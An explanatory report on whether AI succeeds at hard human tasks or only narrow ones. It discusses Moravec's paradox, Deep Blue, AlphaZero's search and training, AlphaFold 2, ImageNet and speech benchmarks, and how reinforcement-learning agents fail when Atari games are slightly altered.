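# Does AI succeed at hard human tasks or only at narrow ones?

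## What is the contrast, and what could explain it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines able to do what people do with their minds, such as playing games, proving theorems, recognising faces or holding a conversation. Progress has been very uneven. Since about 1980, researchers have remarked that machines could do some things people find difficult well before they could do things a small child does without effort.

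A single turn of chess shows the contrast. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have improved since then. They choose moves that hardly anyone could find, but they only output a description of the move, such as which bishop to move and to which square. To carry out the move, a robot has to find the piece in a camera image, steer an arm past the other pieces, grip a small and awkward shape, and release it in the right place. A five-year-old who has never learned the rules can do all of this.

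In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky (1986) concluded that ordinary problems are far more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults call hard. In the late 1960s, he and Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer so that the machine could build with children's blocks. This took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. Some programs found the edges of the blocks in the camera picture, and the machine also had to recognise its own hand. These programs did not work very well, so the team added others that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check that a block was where it appeared to be. Further programs planned the building, moved the hand while using the camera to detect obstacles, and checked that each step had gone as planned.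 The machine also needed a way to avoid making its tower higher with blocks taken from the same tower. To a person this is common sense, but Minsky admitted that nobody knows exactly how people do it.

### The remarks that made the contrast famous

Playing chess well turned out to require only a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor, and the resulting machine could do nothing else. Few people had expected this. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a book about the prospects of machine intelligence, recalled that in the late 1950s several experts thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. The idea was reasonable at the time, because a strong player seems to need abstract concepts, flexible plans and some notion of what the opponent is thinking, and a machine with all of that ought to be able to do much more than play chess.

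Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, described the pattern in his reply to a colleague's letter of January 1981. In the version that Bostrom quotes, AI had succeeded at "essentially everything that requires 'thinking'" but had failed at most of what people and animals do "without thinking". Five years later, Minsky offered a reason why this would surprise people: "we're least aware of what our minds do best." Minsky wrote that people notice simple mental processes that go wrong more than complicated ones that run flawlessly, so their offhand judgments about which abilities are simple deserve little trust.

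The best-known statement of this contrast is by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988). He thought it comparatively easy to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. His explanation was that evolution has had far longer to work on seeing and moving than on abstract thought. The observation is now called Moravec's paradox. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same point in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard."

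All four men were well placed to judge, but none of them based his statement on a list of tasks, a rating of how hard people find each one, and a count of where machines succeeded. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has also objected that the paradox mostly describes what AI researchers choose to work on. The first half of Knuth's remark overstated what the machines of his day could do. In August 1978 the chess player David Levy had beaten the reigning computer champion by three wins to one, with one draw, and theorem-proving programs of that period ran out of memory on any theorem of real interest.

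The dates of these claims also matter, because Knuth, Minsky, Moravec and Pinker were all describing machines built before 1995. In 2014 Bostrom could still write that essentially every AI system in use was narrow, but that is no longer true.

### Kinds of task and kinds of system

An **expert task** is one that people do well only after long training, such as proving theorems. An **instinctive skill** is something that most people, and often other animals, do without deliberate thought, such as grasping a cup or, for humans alone, following a conversation in one's own language. Some tasks fit neither description, such as multiplying two nine-digit numbers in one's head, which takes little schooling to understand but is very hard for nearly everyone.

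Tasks also differ in how much of the problem is defined in advance. A **closed task** has fixed rules, a known set of possible actions and a clear test of success. Chess is closed because its rules determine every legal move and define checkmate as a win. In an **open-ended task**, the goal, the relevant facts or the possible actions are partly missing at the start, and whoever does the task has to supply them. Starting a company is open-ended because the founder must decide what to sell, find out which facts matter and think of things to try. Many tasks fall in between. A driver has a clear destination and traffic rules to follow, but nobody can list in advance everything that might appear on the road.

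A closed task can still have too many possibilities to search. Bostrom gives the example of a system of logic with five axioms and one rule of inference. A program looking for a five-line proof can try all 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. For a fifty-line proof there are 5⁵⁰, about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for any supercomputer to try. So a machine's success at a closed task still needs explaining, because the machine must have some way of ignoring nearly all the possibilities.

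The relevant difference between AI systems is the range of tasks they can attempt. **Narrow AI** is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is a chess engine. A **general-purpose model** is a single trained model that people can give many kinds of task without rebuilding it for each. It is usually a large language model, which is a system trained on very large amounts of text. The sort of model behind ChatGPT, for example, can translate a letter and then look for the mistake in a computer program. The term "general-purpose" refers only to the range of tasks people can give the model, not to how well it does them, so it is a weaker term than "artificial general intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes, and then criticises, the current usage, in which "artificial general intelligence" usually means a roughly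 human level of flexible competence across a wide range of domains, and narrow systems rank below humans even where they excel.

In everyday talk, "narrow" can describe a task or a system, and one can be narrow when the other isn't. A general-purpose model playing chess is a broad system doing a closed task. A robot vacuum cleaner is a narrow system, but it works in a living room, where there may be unexpected objects on the floor, such as a sock.

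Most AI systems of both sorts now contain a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers so that each layer's results feed the next. Suppose the aim is to tell submarines, mines and sea life apart by sonar. The builders collect recordings and label each one with the right answer. The weights start out more or less random, so the network's first answers are worthless. For each recording, the training program measures how far the answer is from the label. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, a procedure called backpropagation, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the answers are mostly right, and if training has gone well, they are also mostly right for new recordings. Bostrom mentions a sonar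 network that did better than human experts, although nobody had worked out beforehand which features of the sound mattered. A large language model gets much of its training in the same way, with a stretch of text as the example and the next word as the right answer.

The programmers of Minsky's block-builder had to write out each step of seeing and grasping. Training a network replaces much of that writing with examples, which is a large advantage for skills that people have but cannot put into words. The network's abilities therefore depend heavily on what the examples covered.

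### Three accounts

Chess is a poor guide to what causes the contrast, because choosing a move and moving a piece differ in two ways, and either could explain it. Choosing a move is hard for people, and it is also a closed task with fixed rules. Moving a piece is easy for people, but the task is open, since the light changes, pieces vary in shape, and a grip can slip in ways that no set of rules covers.

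According to the **reversal account**, the contrast depends on how hard tasks are for humans, with machines doing well at what humans find hard and badly at what humans find easy. This is the literal reading of Pinker's slogan, and many readers have understood the history this way. In *Superintelligence Reading Group*, her notes for an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) summarized his chapter as saying that tasks people thought intellectually demanding had turned out to be easy for AI, while tasks that seem easy, such as identifying objects, had turned out to be hard.

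On the **narrowness account**, machines do well at narrow, closed tasks, however hard humans find them. Machines mastered chess, on this view, because people could write down its rules and check who had won, and the years of study a grandmaster needs are irrelevant. The account can also explain some odd failures in expert work. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) remarks that a medical program of the period might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, since it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Diagnosis is an expert task, but the program could do it only if people gave it nothing but medical cases.

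Block-building can serve as evidence for either view. In the 1970s, a program called SHRDLU followed typed English instructions to move blocks with a robot arm, but both the arm and the blocks were simulated. A defender of the narrowness account will say the program could manage this child's task because its programmer had restricted it to a closed, simulated world. A defender of the reversal account can answer that the simulation removed exactly the instinctive part of the task, since the program didn't have to see or grip anything.

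According to the **creativity account**, machines fail when they must find a new method or try several different ones. One example, from Bostrom's survey of game programs, is Dr. Fill, a crossword program that finished in the top quarter of an American tournament in 2012 among otherwise human contestants. It completed without error the puzzle that people had rated the hardest, but did badly on a couple that required spelling words backwards or writing answers diagonally. Neither of the other accounts obviously covers this case, because a crossword is closed and these puzzles were no harder for people than the one it had solved. To solve them, the program had to notice that the usual way of filling a grid had stopped working and try another.

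Early evidence also counts against the creativity account. The Logic Theorist, a 1950s program, found a proof of one theorem in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* that was much more elegant than the original. In 1981 and 1982 Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, won the American championship of a naval war game with strategies so unorthodox that the organisers changed the rules to block them, though Bostrom credits the wins to the program and a human together. The account's claim depends on what "new" means. A method might be new to the world, new to the machine, or merely something the builders had not put in, and the claim is much bolder in the last sense than in the first.

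The names of the three accounts are only for convenience and do not correspond to schools of researchers. One person can accept more than one of them, since a machine may fail at a task both because the task is open-ended and because it needs a new idea.

All three accounts are also easy to protect from evidence. Bostrom quotes a complaint by John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The word "narrow" can be used in a similar way. When a machine succeeds at a task, people can usually find some sense in which the task was narrow, and when it fails, they can say the task must have needed creativity. The accounts make real predictions only if we classify the task from its description, before looking at the result.

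### Four cases that separate them

The four cases in the table separate the properties that occur together in chess. A machine "does well" here if it matches an ordinary person at an instinctive skill or a trained professional at an expert task.

| Test case | Reversal account | Narrowness account | Creativity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching two photographs of a face (instinctive skill, closed form) | Machines do badly | Machines do well | No prediction |
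| Choosing and carrying out research (expert task, open form) | Machines do well | Machines do badly | Machines do badly wherever the research needs a new method |
| A small closed puzzle that needs a new method | No prediction until one knows how hard people find the puzzle | Machines do well | Machines do badly |
| Household chores (broad but routine work) | Machines do badly | Machines do badly | No prediction |

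Face matching is the cleanest test between the reversal and narrowness accounts. An automatic passport gate, for example, decides whether two pictures show the same person. Nearly everyone recognises faces easily, so the reversal account predicts that AI will fail at this task. The narrowness account predicts that it will succeed, because the task has a yes-or-no answer and is not open-ended.

Research reverses the combination, since only people with long training do it well and part of the job is deciding what to work on. In October 2014, Grace asked her readers whether research is like board games or like seeing. The wording of the task matters a lot, because a request for only a computer-checkable proof of a precisely stated theorem is a closed task, on which the narrowness account predicts success. Only research in which the machine also has to find the question tests the account's prediction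 of failure.

A puzzle that needs a new method is narrow but also requires creativity, so it can test those two explanations against each other. The diagonal crossword is an example. It has a small grid, fixed letters, a definite solution, and a trick that the solver has not met. We can't get a prediction from the reversal account until somebody tries the puzzle on people. On that account, machines should fail if children solve it easily and succeed if it takes an expert.

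Each household chore is familiar, but kitchens differ, and people don't write down where the pans go. Moravec (2000) pointed out in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that even if computers soon automated most work with information, a larger number of essential physical tasks, including cleaning and repair, would remain. The reversal and narrowness accounts both predict that machines will do chores badly, so a robot's failure to tidy a kitchen wouldn't show which account is right. A robot that could tidy any kitchen would be evidence against both.

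On the creativity account, machines fail at tasks that require new methods. This implies nothing about matching faces or washing up, which do not require them, so those two cells of the table are left empty. On a stronger version, the inability to devise new methods is the only thing holding machines back. Machines should then succeed at both tasks, so a robot that cannot manage routine housework would refute this version.

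## How did specialised programs reach expert level, and did the same approach work for instinctive skills?

Chess, Go and protein folding are the best-known hard problems that specialised programs have mastered. The programs worked in quite different ways, but people had first turned each problem into a closed task. From about 2012, researchers did the same with parts of seeing and hearing, and within a few years machines matched people at those too. This is strong evidence against the reversal account.

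### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ over six games, chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to each, then the answers to each reply, forming a tree of positions with the current one at its root. The tree was too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stopped at some depth and scored the positions at that depth with a formula called the evaluation function. It then worked back towards the root using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that Deep Blue picks the move with the highest score at its turns and Kasparov picks the move with the lowest at his.

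Most branches of the tree don't affect the choice of move. Suppose Deep Blue is comparing two moves, and Kasparov's best reply to the first leaves a score of 3. If the first reply it examines to the second move leaves a score of 2, the program can reject that move without examining the other replies, because Kasparov can already hold it to 2 or less. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer, but how much work it saves depends on how early the program examines good moves. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, three moves by each side lead to 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. If the program always examined the best move first, it would need to score only about 86,000 of them.

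Programmers put chess knowledge into their programs mainly through the evaluation function, which scores a position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual design, which Deep Blue largely shared. Experts choose features of a position, such as the pieces each side has, the safety of the kings and the structure of the pawns. Each feature gets a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. If an extra pawn adds 1 and an exposed king subtracts 0.4, a position with both has a score of 0.6. The score is misleading in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so programs search further until the captures are over.

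IBM built much of this into hardware. According to slides from a talk at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the aim was to put every evaluation term from the chess books on one chip, along with terms for every known weakness of chess computers. The machine had 480 of these chips and examined 200 million positions a second on average. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) put Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

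For the first moves of a game, Deep Blue could skip the search and use an opening book of about 4,000 positions, with replies that grandmasters had prepared by hand. It also had tables of solved endgames. The program found moves that its builders could not have found, but people supplied nearly all of the criteria it used to judge positions.

### AlphaZero

This approach did not work for Go, where two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Programmers could easily build the tree, but they had no good formula for scoring the positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, Go is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, so the program had to learn the knowledge for itself.

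DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built a series of programs that did this. AlphaGo learned first from human experts' games and then by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese game similar to chess.

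AlphaZero's neural network does the job of the handwritten formula and also suggests moves. It takes a position *s* and gives two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The list **p** gives each move a probability, which is roughly how promising the move looks before any search. The number *v* estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

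The search builds its tree through many short trips, called simulations. Each one starts at the current position and goes down the tree until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet. At every step it takes the move *a* with the largest value of *Q*(*s*,*a*) + *U*(*s*,*a*), where

*U*(*s*,*a*) = *c* × *P*(*s*,*a*) × √(Σ<sub>b</sub> *N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

- *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value that earlier simulations found after move *a*.
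- *P*(*s*,*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the move.
- *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and the sum under the root adds up these counts for all the moves *b* available in the position.
- *c* sets how much the search explores.

*Q* is higher for moves that have done well so far. *U* is higher for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the count in the denominator grows. In AlphaZero, *c* increases as the search goes on, following a formula given in *Chess AI* (2021). With the constants in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), 800 simulations add only about 0.04 to *c*.

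Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run nine simulations from it. Taking *c* as 1, the square root is √9 = 3, and the numbers might be:

| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 3 / 7 = 0.21 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 3 / 3 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.2 × 3 / 2 = 0.30 | 0.00 |

The tenth simulation takes move B, then uses the same rule to choose the opponent's reply. This leads to a new position with our player to move. The network gives the position a value of −0.7, so B looks worse than before. The program carries this value back up the path, crediting the opponent's reply with +0.7, since one side's loss is the other's gain, and B with −0.7. B's three results add up to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.3, so its average falls to −0.1. When the program recalculates the table, A has the highest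 total, at 0.33, so the eleventh simulation takes A.

When the simulations end, the program chooses its move based on the visit counts. After ten simulations, A would have 60% of the visits, B 30% and C 10%. The network's original probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, so the search has shifted 10 percentage points from C to A.

Training uses this difference. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, with 800 simulations for each move. For every position it stores the shares of visits, **π**, and the eventual result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

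*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.9², or 0.81. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the example it is 0.94, and it would be 0.90 if the network had suggested 60%, 30% and 10%. The last term discourages very large weights. Its *c* is a different constant from the one in the search rule.

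This method lets a program improve itself because the search usually chooses better moves than the network alone. The network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports how much the search added in AlphaGo Zero, using the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone rated 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, and the same network with search rated 5,185.

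To train for chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. Silver and colleagues then matched it against Stockfish, a leading chess program of the older type, and AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Chess programmers complained that the conditions, including a fixed minute for each move, had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind's post on the final results, *AlphaZero*, reports later tests that address much of this complaint. With three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six. It also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. The programs still ran on different kinds of hardware, so the matches don't isolate the effect of the method.

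AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in that match and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero could manage with so few because its network quickly ruled out most moves. Averaging also helps, because a learned evaluation sometimes makes bad mistakes and minimax can carry a single one back to the root. When the search averages many positions, these errors tend to cancel out.

According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one for chess cannot play Go, so AlphaZero is still narrow AI in this report's terms.

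### AlphaFold 2

Go and chess have exact rules, so a program can practise against itself for as long as its owner can pay for the computing. Biology has no equivalent of this self-play. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure the shape, but this takes specialists months and sometimes years. Predicting the shape from the amino acid sequence alone had been an open problem for about fifty years.

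DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 takes as its main input a protein's sequence of amino acids, along with an alignment of that sequence with those of related proteins from many species. It can also use known structures of similar proteins. The alignment shows which places in the chain tend to change together over evolution, and two distant places that do so probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines such clues and outputs a position in space for each atom. Its developers trained it mainly on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and put in a public database.

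The main test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind competition in which entrants use protein sequences to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and many structural biologists regard a score above about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

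### Who did the hard part?

All three systems needed people to set up the problem, but people gave AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 less of the solution than they gave Deep Blue.

| System | Rules and goal from people | Representation from people | Feedback | What the machine found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules of chess; win the game | A tree of positions; handwritten features | Scores from a formula that people wrote and tuned | The best move it could reach by search |
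| AlphaZero | Rules of each game; get the best result | A tree of positions; the board as a stack of grids | Results of its own games | How to judge a position, which moves to consider, openings and strategy |
| AlphaFold 2 | Some constraints from chemistry and geometry; predict the measured shape | Aligned sequences; atoms as points in space | Structures measured in laboratories | How patterns in sequences relate to shapes |

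Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist who has written a book on artificial general intelligence, thinks people did nearly all of the difficult work. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that AI has succeeded only on what the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called well-structured problems, which are much the same as closed tasks. Where the original problem was messier, he argues, a person gave it structure first. He says computers had practically no way to play expert chess until somebody thought of representing the game as a tree, after which the computer only had to follow the branches.

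Roitblat calls this reliance on people "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 human contributions to recent generative models, from the training data to the choice of problem, and only one machine contribution, adjusting the parameters. He compares crediting the machine to praising a marathon runner who drove to within a few feet of the finish.

Roitblat also thinks the ability machines lack is different in kind from the one they have. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, he separates path problems, where the solver is given a representation and has to find a route through it, from insight problems, where the solver has to find the representation. One of his examples is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement, but a person may notice that each domino covers one black and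 one white square, while the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't fit. The same reasoning immediately settles the question for larger boards too.

AlphaGo found strategy that nobody had given it. In the second game against Lee, its 37th move placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play in that position. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about one time in 10,000. The move helped it win the game, and professionals later studied it. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

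Some of AlphaGo's ideas may have come from the human games it learned from, but AlphaGo Zero saw none. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

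Roitblat is right that people formulated these problems. They chose chess for AlphaZero and represented it as a tree. But that doesn't mean formulating the problem was the hard part. Go programmers had represented their game as a tree for decades, and the best programs before AlphaGo still played only at the level of strong amateurs. They lacked a way to judge positions, which no human knew how to write down. "Parameter adjustment" describes how AlphaZero acquired that judgment, much as "changes in the connections between neurons" might describe how a person learned chess, but neither phrase settles how much the learner achieved.

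Move 37 also refutes the strongest version of the creativity account, that machines can do only what their builders put in. It does not refute the weaker claim that machines cannot notice that their whole approach is wrong and look for another. AlphaGo did not have to do this to find the move, which was one of a few hundred legal moves it had been built to compare.

### Seeing and hearing as closed tasks

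Success at games can't show whether the reversal account or the narrowness account is right. We can test the two accounts on recognising objects, faces and speech, because these skills are instinctive but researchers have reduced each to a closed task with a fixed form of answer and a large set of examples.

The standard object-recognition task came from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010, an annual competition gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories and scored their programs on new pictures. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

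Early entrants relied on visual features that researchers had designed, and the best of them had an error of 28.2% in 2010. This changed in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network built at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes a network with 60 million adjustable parameters. Its first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides small filters over its input and records where a pattern occurs. Filters in the first layer typically come to detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. AlexNet's builders chose the layers and supplied the labels, but the network learned its filters through backpropagation, so nobody had to write edge-finding programs by hand as Minsky's students had.

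AlexNet cut the winning error to 16.4%. Over the next five years, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), later winners lowered it to 2.25%, and the organisers then retired the classification contest.

Face matching is the cleanest test between the two accounts. Researchers used pairs of pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs of public figures. FaceNet, a Google system from 2015, turned each face into a list of 128 numbers. Training moved the lists for two pictures of the same person closer together and the lists for different people further apart, so the system could match faces by measuring the distance between their lists.

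Transcription made speech recognition a closed task. In the Switchboard test, a system transcribes recorded telephone conversations, and every wrong, missing or added word counts as an error. Neural networks began to replace older statistical models around 2011 and 2012, and cut errors on telephone speech by about a third.

| Task and measure | Machine error | Human error on the same task |
|---|---|---|
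| Labelling ImageNet photographs (top-5 error) | 28.2% (2010), 16.4% (2012), 6.7% (2014), 3.57% (2015), 2.25% (2017) | 5.1% and 12.0% for two annotators |
| Matching faces (wrong decisions) | 2.65% (DeepFace, 2014), 0.37% (FaceNet, 2015) | 2.47% on closely cropped pictures |
| Transcribing Switchboard calls (word errors) | 5.8% (Microsoft, 2016), 5.1% (Microsoft, 2017) | 5.9% by Microsoft's measurement, 5.1% by IBM's |

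These figures show when machines caught up with people on particular tests, but they are little help in judging what systems can do in 2026.

The human baselines are also less reliable than they look. The 5.1% error rate for ImageNet came from one person, who had trained for the task and had example pictures of every category on screen. The second annotator in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) had an error rate of 12.0%. Many human errors came from forgetting that a category existed or being unable to tell apart some of the 120 breeds of dog, and had little to do with eyesight. Telling breeds apart is closer to an expert task than to an instinctive skill, so part of the machines' advantage came from knowledge most people don't have.

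The labels are doubtful. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), people who checked them chose some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the pictures. Allowing five guesses reduces this problem, but a difference of one or two percentage points may partly reflect how well a system has learned the collection's labelling patterns. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which made the first published claim to have beaten the 5.1% figure, warned that its result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

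The other human baselines also depend on how they were measured. People misjudge about 0.8% of the face pairs when they can see hair and background, compared with 2.47% when they can't. Microsoft announced human parity on Switchboard in 2016, but IBM then found that careful transcribers made fewer mistakes than Microsoft had reported. The reversal account is still wrong, because by 2017 machines were at least close to human accuracy on all three tasks.

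The dates also count against the account, because expert and instinctive tasks are mixed together in the order machines succeeded at them. Machines beat the world champion at chess in 1997, drew level with people at matching faces and labelling photographs in 2014 and 2015, beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, reached roughly human accuracy at transcribing telephone calls in 2016 and 2017, and predicted protein structures well in 2020. DeepMind also borrowed some of its approach to Go from work on an instinctive task, basing AlphaGo Zero's network on the best designs for image recognition.

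Within Go, too, how hard a skill was for humans was a poor predictor of how hard it was for a program. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in its training, after it had learned many subtler ideas.

A defender of the reversal account can object that labelling photographs isn't really seeing. A person in a kitchen decides where to look, works out what is behind the kettle and uses this to pick up a cup. Roitblat makes a similar point with Bongard problems, puzzles that show two sets of six drawings and ask what distinguishes the sets. One developer trained a network on a million simple images, then gave it a simplified version of the puzzles in which it only had to choose which of two new drawings belonged with a set. The network did fairly well, but Roitblat argues that the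 developer had removed the need to come up with the concept, which was the point of the original puzzle.

The objection is fair, but it supports the narrowness account. If machines perform an instinctive skill badly until people narrow the task, and well afterwards, the narrowing explains the difference, because the skill is easy for people in both versions. Both accounts still predict failure on the original task.

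The narrowness account also doesn't explain when programs will succeed. Go had fixed rules and a clear winner throughout the decades when programs played it badly. Labelling ImageNet pictures was just as closed a task in 2010, when the best program missed more than a quarter of them, as in 2017. Between those dates, networks became better at learning from the examples, and more computing power became available to train them. Useful feedback is much easier to collect for a closed task, whether from millions of games, thousands of measured proteins or a million labelled photographs, but somebody still has to collect it and find a network that can learn from it.

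## What happens to a specialised program when its task changes slightly?

A program that beats every human at a task may have learned to handle only the situations that came up in training. Its score on the original task can't show whether it has, so researchers change the task in a way that makes it no harder for people, then test the program again without retraining it.

Researchers can change a task's surface details, such as the colour of the ball in a video game, or its rules, such as how an opponent moves. They can also leave both alone and steer the program into positions that were rare in its training. On a simple reading, the reversal and narrowness accounts both predict that the program will still succeed in all three cases, because the task remains as hard for people and as closed as before.

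### Video games with small alterations

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, used A3C, then a leading method for learning games by trial and error, to train a program on the standard game. After training, they raised the paddle by a few pixels, and the program averaged 0.6 points a game. In a version with an extra wall in the middle of the screen, it averaged 9.6.

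Their own program averaged 41.4 and 35.2 on the same two versions. It learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits the paddle, and plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Those rules still hold when the paddle is higher. The program received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, which made its job easier, but A3C averaged only 11.1 with the raised paddle when given similar information.

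This experiment is weaker than it looks. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so nobody can tell how far its score fell when the game changed. They also trained A3C on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later studies use, so it may never have played well.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided both problems. They tested agents that had trained on 200 million frames of each game, and altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory. The table gives scores before and after the alterations for agents trained with two widely used methods, PPO and IMPALA.

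| Game and change | Kind of change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | Surface | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks turned red | Surface | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | Rules | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | Rules | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |

In Pong, each side tries to bat a ball past the other, and the standard opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The PPO agent went wrong because it relied on the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced its choices had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The shortcut was discovered only when the opponent stopped following the ball.

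In Freeway, the player helps a chicken across a busy road. Stopping all the cars makes this trivial, yet the PPO agent did much worse. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Removing the monkeys cut PPO's score from 13,525 to 0. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since punching monkeys earns points. The agent could still have collected fruit or reached the joey, but it had apparently learned to fight monkeys instead.

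Some agents handled some of the changes well. PPO played no worse when the bricks were red, and IMPALA's average across the altered games stayed above expert human level. Agents given lists of objects coped well with new colours but mostly failed when the gameplay changed. Most of the methods date from 2015 to 2020, but i-DQN, from 2025, did no better with the red paddle and ball. Its score fell from 259 to 8.

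About 130 people also played, each on one of 15 games. Their scores rose on 13 of the altered games, fell slightly on one, and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they had 15 minutes on the altered game and could learn as they played, while the agents' weights were fixed. That practice might matter for a new maze, but hardly anyone would need it for a change such as a red ball.

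### New photographs of familiar things

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on a milder change. They collected a new set of test pictures, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and they meant to keep the categories and style of picture the same. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although the classifiers that did better on the old pictures generally also did better on the new ones.

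Researchers dispute how much of this drop was due to the classifiers. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the selection process had made the new pictures slightly harder, and that only about 3.6 points of the drop remained after correcting for this. But in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues found that trained people were equally accurate on both sets, while every classifier did worse on the new one. Even the larger estimate is far smaller than the drop in performance on Breakout.

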